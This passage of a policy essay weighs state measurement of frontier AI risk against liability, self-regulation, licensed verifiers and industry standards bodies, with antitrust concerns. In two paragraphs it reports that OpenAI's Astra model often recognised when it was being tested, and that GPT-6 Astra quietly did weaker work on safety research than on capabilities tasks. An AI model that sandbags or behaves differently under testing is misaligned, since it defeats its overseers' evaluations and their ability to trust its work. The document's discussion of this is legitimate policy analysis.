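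Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime. Khan agrees that existing law is stronger than AI executives suggest, since companies already have duties not to be negligent or deceive consumers, but she also wants compulsory testing. Amodei likewise wants both liability and compulsory testing. Liability has two drawbacks as a substitute for measurement. It mostly applies after someone has been harmed, and the injured person has to prove what went wrong from records the company holds.

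Customers who dislike a company's safety record can buy from someone else, but an accident may also harm people who never used the product, such as patients in a hospital that loses power in an AI-driven cyberattack. Liability is weakest for the largest accidents, because a bankrupt company can't pay for all the damage. Suppose a company could spend $1 billion a year to halve its annual risk of a $500 billion accident, from 1% to 0.5%. The public would save $2.5 billion a year on average. If the company would go bankrupt after paying $100 billion, it would save only $0.5 billion a year on average, so it would have no commercial reason to spend the $1 billion, or to spend much on finding out how large the risk is.

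Ramos concludes in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong* that companies that profit from AI shouldn't be the only ones to assess its risks and decide how much risk society accepts. Altman's partial answer, given in a Politico interview and quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), is that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Those benefits also reach people who aren't customers, so a rule that considered only harm would be too strict. But weighing the benefits against the risks requires trustworthy figures for the risks.

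### What officials know

Opponents of state measurement argue that officials will choose measures badly, because choosing well takes expertise and the experts work for the companies. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* says that nobody in government can or should try to work out the rules, and prefers self-regulation. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, written early in 2026, is harder to dismiss because it also criticises the existing reliance on "faith in the frontier labs". It still opposed safety standards at the time because it doubted that policymakers could design good ones. Amodei accepts some of this, writing that regulators often lack the information they need and that a technology's effects can be hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily.

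Wheeler reaches the opposite conclusion from much the same premise. He argued in *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation* (2024) that existing agencies lack the necessary culture, structure and staff, so the government should probably create a new one. Britain's AI Security Institute has since shown that a government can hire enough specialists to run difficult tests, though it hasn't had to write rules. Officials are also ignorant partly because the companies keep most of the evidence. Requiring companies to report a few basic figures takes much less expertise than setting a safe limit, and it would help officials learn enough to set one later.

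A measure written into law can also become outdated, and the people who benefit from it will then defend it, as European carmakers did with the formula for plug-in hybrids. Wildeford cites the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law meant to protect the environment, whose full reviews can take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects. Amodei says he did not ask for binding rules in 2023 and 2024 because rules written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks.

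Legislators can avoid part of this problem by assigning an agency to choose the measure instead of specifying it in law. The agency could then replace a test that models had learned to recognise without waiting for Congress. Frequent changes would make trends hard to follow, but running the old and new measures side by side for a year would help. Companies could still lobby the agency to keep an easy measure.

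### The comfort of an official pass

An official certificate may make people less careful. Suppose that ten of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a government test catches six of them and clears every safe model. Four dangerous models would go on sale instead of ten, which would reduce harm if people used them as they would have without the test. But if official approval leads people to give those models three times as much access to important systems, the expected harm is 4 × 3 = 12 units, compared with ten without the test. In this example, the test makes the public safer only if approval raises access by a factor of less than 2.5.

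This kind of mistake is easy to make with current tests. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. A government laboratory would have faced the same uncertainty, and the most useful thing it could have published was a statement that it couldn't determine whether the model was safe.

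Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warns that any outside testing could become a "checkbox exercise". In Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, she says testers can't change companies' behaviour unless there are also measurement standards, ways to report failures, a duty to fix them and clear responsibility for doing so. A company might also use a certificate as a defence in court. Amodei would rule this out, since he thinks complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from liability.

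### Capture, politics and secrets

Sacks argues that large companies want regulation because they can afford it. They have the best-informed lobbyists, a complicated approval process costs small competitors relatively more, and officials may come to depend on the companies for advice. The result is regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it regulates. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), on a site sympathetic to Sacks, quotes him calling a testing agency a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Wheeler (2024), in *Licensing AI is not the answer*, also thought licensing would harm competition, but still wanted standards and a regulator to enforce them.

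*The American Conservative* adds that the evaluators Amodei favours have ties to Anthropic, which it says is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. That is a serious conflict of interest, but it arose under a voluntary arrangement, and a law could prohibit it.

Exempting small companies would address much of the concern about cost. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose AI research costs over $1 billion a year, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). But if compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue from a company at the revenue threshold and 0.04% from one that earned $50 billion. The exemption also doesn't address large developers' influence over the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet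 With A Press Office* (2026) that regulating the largest developers would let them write the rules.

Politicians could misuse a testing agency too. Sacks predicts that officials would hold back models until their developers dealt with "disinformation" and other disfavoured speech, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). The same article reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. It says it got about 90 minutes' warning and no detailed explanation.

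The June order shows that the government can act abruptly, but it is a poor argument against a testing law, because the government issued it without one. A law can require the government to give reasons and publish its criteria in advance, and can give companies a right of appeal. Anthropic's draft bill would allow only the Commerce Department to seek a halt, and only from a federal judge in Washington. The bill may limit the government too much. It would permit a halt only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

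State measurement would also give more organizations access to companies' secrets. If a company, a verifier and an agency each hold a sensitive file and each has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 6%, compared with 2% if only the company holds it. Mowshowitz thinks companies are giving their new embedded evaluators less than the promised employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. Inspectors could lower the risk by reading the most sensitive records on company premises and taking figures off site rather than training methods or model weights.

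A government may not want accurate figures. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that states have always tried to control powerful technologies, and that trusting this process blindly could put frontier AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". A state has a reason to keep quiet about what a model can do if it uses the model for its own cyber operations, and a reason to announce that AI is safe if it relies on AI for economic growth. The Associated Press notes in *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) that AI has been a major driver of recent American growth and that Trump has shown little interest in regulating it.

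No design can make a government neutral, but the federal government need not be the only body that measures. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, so a state agency could publish figures that federal officials would rather not collect. Anthropic's draft bill would partly undermine this arrangement because, according to Baker Botts, it would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

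### Would compulsion make companies say less?

Another objection is that compulsory reporting would make companies less candid. Companies find most of their failures through voluntary searches. If each failure that a company reports leads to a fine or a lawsuit, it will search less, write less down and have lawyers draft what it does report. Suppose a careful search finds 20 near misses and a careless one finds two. If the fine is $1 million for each near miss, the careful search costs the company $18 million more in fines.

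The nuclear industry's experience gives this some support. The Los Angeles Times article on nuclear power distinguishes between regulating to learn about new risks and regulating to punish companies that break rules, and it attributes INPO's success to sticking to the former. California's law also provides slight evidence of the problem. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for the law separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which he sees as one submission for the law and another "for real". The compliance framework may be less candid than the policy, but Anthropic did keep publishing the policy.

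US aviation has dealt with the conflict by having one agency collect safety reports and another enforce the rules. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people, and investigators learned that a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks earlier. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a system for reporting near misses. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 NASA has received the reports and removed the names. A pilot who files within ten days can generally avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but not for a crime or an accident.

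Confidential reporting in aviation supports the argument from candour only in part. Pilots value the promise of leniency because the FAA can otherwise punish them, and airlines must still report accidents by law. The voluntary reports are also unsuitable as a safety metric. If reports of one kind of near miss rise from 200 to 300, pilots may be making more mistakes or reporting more of them. Confidential reports are good for discovering a danger, but measuring how common it is means requiring everyone to count it.

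Anonymity would be harder in AI. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only a few frontier developers, so a description of an incident would often identify the company. Reports from individual employees to a body with no power to punish would be closer to the aviation model.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. A regulator with a fixed list of metrics would probably not have asked for this comparison, and a badly designed penalty could suppress findings like it.

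But California's law, which fines companies for misleading statements about catastrophic risk, had been in force for ten months by then, and OpenAI still published. Moderate compulsion evidently doesn't stop every company from publishing. One report also can't show how many similar findings companies have withheld. The sensible rule is to penalise a company for hiding an incident or failing to fix its cause, not for finding it.

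### An industry body, licensed verifiers or common definitions

Several proposals would combine the companies' expertise with the state's authority. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, suggested a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokers who deal with the American public must generally belong to FINRA and fund it. A federal agency supervises FINRA, which writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body that would test advanced models before release.

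Such a body could pay well enough to hire specialists and could change its tests quickly. Critics disagree about who would control it. Ramos thinks that the companies would have too much influence over how it worked and who paid for it. Sacks calls the "self" in self-regulation a fig leaf, because the body would answer to the government and approve models. Both could be right, depending on the body's design. It would resemble the chemical industry's early code if membership were voluntary and company executives made up the board, but it would be close to a regulator if membership were compulsory and the federal government supervised it. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting a similar offer from AI executives to the G7 governments, but adding government and civil society to the process.

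The Frontier Act, the bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, is based on licensed private verifiers. A new under secretary of commerce would issue the licences, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Verifiers would ease the government's shortage of staff and have a right of access that evaluators now lack.

Verifiers would not necessarily be independent. Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic propone una legge sulla sicurezza dell'AI*. That rule wouldn't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient evaluator next time, which was the weakness in Gujarat before the reforms. Someone also has to decide what verifiers measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance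 of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for national rules for describing the override of state laws in much more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors.

The least ambitious option is for the state to define a few figures and for companies to measure them, as American chemical plants do. This would need few officials, and companies would have to disclose few secrets. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues favour greater transparency and more government expertise, but want to avoid a new regulatory apparatus that would be easy to misuse. They aren't sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm, so their support for better information doesn't depend on wanting a slowdown.

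| Proposal | Who chooses the measure | Who takes it | What it fixes | What it leaves unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry standards body | The body, perhaps under federal supervision | The body's testers | Shortage of experts, slow rules, incompatible tests | Company influence, and non-members if joining is voluntary |
| Licensed private verifiers | The state, or verifiers within its rules | Private organisations | Shortage of officials, lack of access | Dependence on the company that hires them |
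| State definitions with company measurement | The state | The company | Selective and incompatible figures | False figures, unless someone audits them |

None of these would solve the problem of models that recognise tests. They can be combined, since a verifier could audit figures defined by the state.

### The antitrust question

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, even those with a good purpose. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. AI companies that agreed with each other to delay their models could face a similar challenge, because customers would lose the benefit of competition between them. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

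Khan opposes an exemption because she sees it as part of a plan to let the companies police themselves. *The American Conservative* warns that it could create a cartel. Sacks argues that a company worried about its own model can slow down without asking for anything in return. Slowing down alone would be legal, but it would put the cautious company at a disadvantage.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree on. Companies that share a definition of a serious incident can still release better products, but a joint limit on the pace of progress stops them from doing so. That part of Amodei's September plan is therefore harder to reconcile with antitrust law than Anthropic's call for comparable figures. Exchanging detailed data could also cause problems, since a competitor might work out a company's plans from how it divides its computing power.

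Wheeler and Levin (2024), in *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, recommend a supervised process for setting standards and continuing oversight of whether companies comply. Supervision would make it harder for companies to use safety meetings to discuss prices or release dates, though an industry body might still need legal protection for decisions that kept a model off the market. Definitions set by the state avoid most of the antitrust risk, because companies can each obey the same law without making agreements with each other. They can send sensitive figures to a state agency, which can publish them after a delay.
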